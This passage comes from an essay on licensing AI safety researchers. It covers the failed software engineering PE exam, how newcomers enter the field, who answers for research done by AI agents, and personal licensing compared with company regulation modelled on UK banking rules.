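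A task force led by the software safety researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson found practical problems too. The first engineering examination covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers need. Examiners revised their questions about every three years, too slowly to keep up with computing. And because company employees were exempt, hardly anyone who wrote safety-critical software would have needed the licence.

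Supporters of licensing continued to argue that the public deserved protection from bad software in power grids and emergency dispatch systems. In 2013 they got a specialised examination, developed by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two IEEE bodies and the Texas licensing board (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018). Only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings, and NCEES, the council that runs the examinations, dropped it after April 2019.

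The low turnout is weak evidence about whether a compulsory licence would improve software, because most programmers had no reason to get a voluntary one. A law for AI could remove the exemption for employees and leave out the thermodynamics, but the ACM's objection would be harder to address. If a state licensed AI safety researchers today, the public might reasonably conclude that a licensed researcher knows how to make a powerful model safe.

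A licence would also affect lawsuits. Communications of the ACM reported in 2002 that American courts had consistently refused to treat bad programming as professional malpractice, partly because programmers had no licence. Choi argues in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that courts should for now apply strict liability to AI, under which whoever is responsible pays for harm even if they were careful. He would keep the malpractice standard for later, and for matters of judgement on which experts disagree. If courts followed him, victims could get compensation without a court first having to define a competent AI engineer.

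### How people get into AI safety research

AI safety has no required credential. Some researchers come from doctoral programmes in computer science, but many take a short online course, such as one from the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, and then apply for a mentored programme. MATS, based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, and Anthropic runs a similar fellowship. Applicants can get into either without a doctorate if they can show that they do good work. Others begin by posting research on LessWrong, or live on a small grant while they try to produce some.

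Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to establish the study of what happens inside models, has no university degree. Neel Nanda, who has led a team in the same area at Google DeepMind, has no doctorate. Connor Leahy, the hacker who rebuilt GPT-2, later founded an AI safety company.

These are famous successes, and nobody keeps a list of the people who entered the same way and produced bad research. A required credential could at least ensure that everyone had studied statistics and experimental design, and knew how to handle dangerous information. It would also give newcomers time working with experienced scientists, which is how most scientists seem to learn the norms. Many newcomers now learn from mentors at the frontier labs, and may also pick up the labs' habits about secrecy.

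Training for a credential would take a long time. An American doctorate often takes five or six years, so a student who began one when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 might still be writing the dissertation. A small field would also have to spare some of its best people to teach and examine. They would presumably test for the approaches they already believe in, which is a danger in a community that critics describe as an intellectual monoculture. Sharma (2025), who wants to bind individual AI engineers to a duty to "do no harm", discusses the related risk that a profession will use licensing to protect itself.

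If the credential were also a condition of publishing, it would violate universalism. If someone with no qualifications finds a way round a model's safeguards, the finding is still true, and the developer needs to hear about it.

Short certificates for particular tasks would do less harm than a licence for all AI researchers. For example, a government could require them only for staff who test whether models can help people make biological weapons. Software certificates failed because employers ignored them, but a government that commissions the tests can insist on certified staff.

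### Who is responsible when AI agents do the research?

Licensing is based on the assumption that people do the work. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, imagine a scientist who assigns a project to an AI agent and returns two weeks later to find the experiments finished and the paper drafted. They argue that the agent can't be an author, however much of the work it did, because it can't take moral responsibility for the result.

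Resnik and colleagues base their argument on the difference between causing something and being to blame for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, the child has caused the damage, but we blame the parent who should have been watching. In their view, current AI agents are like the child because they do not understand moral duties or have any motive of their own to fulfil them. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower standard for moral agency, and that future systems might meet even a high one.

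There is also a practical reason to keep responsibility with people. A scientist who fabricates data may lose her job and her reputation, and fear of this deters others. It is hard to see what comparable penalty would deter an AI agent. If a court could hold the agent responsible, the company that sold or used it would probably benefit most.

Resnik and colleagues say the human scientist must supervise the agents closely, disclose what they did, and answer for the work after publication. They hold the scientist to blame if an agent invents data. Universities do not usually hold a professor fully responsible for a student's fraud, so critics may find this harsh, but a student can be punished for her own fraud. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes a "responsibility gap" when nobody answers for an agent's. US rules on research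 misconduct already cover both deliberate fraud and recklessness, and Resnik and colleagues think it is reckless to publish an agent's output without reviewing it.

Close supervision will be difficult at the scale on which companies now use agents. Anthropic's search for a new enzyme system, for example, took nearly 20,000 agent-hours. Even if the agents worked no faster than people, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to watch them. Someone who checked 1 per cent of the work would need five weeks and could easily miss a crucial step.

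Resnik and colleagues would accept slower research in exchange for accountability. A company racing its competitors may not, and a rule that every scientist must closely supervise every agent would then become a formality. A more realistic rule would require a named person to approve the final claim, after checks that she chose and can defend. Pennock takes a similar view in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, where he regards authorship as more about authorising a paper as a fair account of the evidence than about writing it.

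An engineer who approves a bridge design has not drawn every beam, but she can lose her licence if she had no good reason to trust the design. A licence for AI could work in the same way. It would bind whoever approves a safety claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model, whether people or agents ran the tests.

AI agents also weaken the case that Strümke and colleagues make for licensing every developer. A manager whose licensed staff all refuse a task can give it to an agent, which has no licence to lose. But if the law required a licensed person to approve each release, the manager would still need to find one who was willing.

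### License the person or regulate the company?

Companies own the models, decide who may examine them and receive the profits, so they should bear most of the duties. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already take this approach. But SB 53's fines are trivial for the largest labs, while losing a career would matter a great deal to the person who approved a false claim.

| Problem | Licence for the person who approves a release | Rules for the company |
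|---|---|---|
| Someone knowingly approves a false safety claim | A disciplinary body can bar her from approving models anywhere | A regulator can fine the company, but she may get the same job elsewhere |
| Managers overrule a safety researcher | She can refuse approval, if the law requires it | The company must follow its published policy, which it can weaken |
| Many small decisions add up to a dangerous model | It may be unfair to blame one person | The company answers for the whole |
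| AI agents did most of the work | She answers for the checks she relied on | The company answers for how it used them |
| The company never releases the model | The licence does not apply, unless the law also covers internal use | A regulator can inspect the company's internal use |

British banking combines the two. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament created a system that requires regulators to approve a bank's senior managers and gives each manager written responsibilities. It has been in force since 2016. Banks remain liable for their own conduct. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. He kept his job, but one of the regulators later banned him from senior posts in the industry in a separate case.

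An AI law based on this approach could require each frontier lab to name the executive who decides on releases and the researcher who vouches for the safety evidence. Only a few dozen people would hold these roles, so regulators could vet them individually without an examination. Everyone else could enter the field, publish and criticise as freely as they do now.

The researcher who approves a model would need protection, because otherwise the company could replace her with someone more willing to approve it. The law could require her to explain a refusal in writing, and require the company to send that explanation to the regulator and to her replacement. The replacement could still approve the model, but if it then caused the harm her predecessor had described, she would find it hard to claim before a disciplinary panel that she had not been warned.
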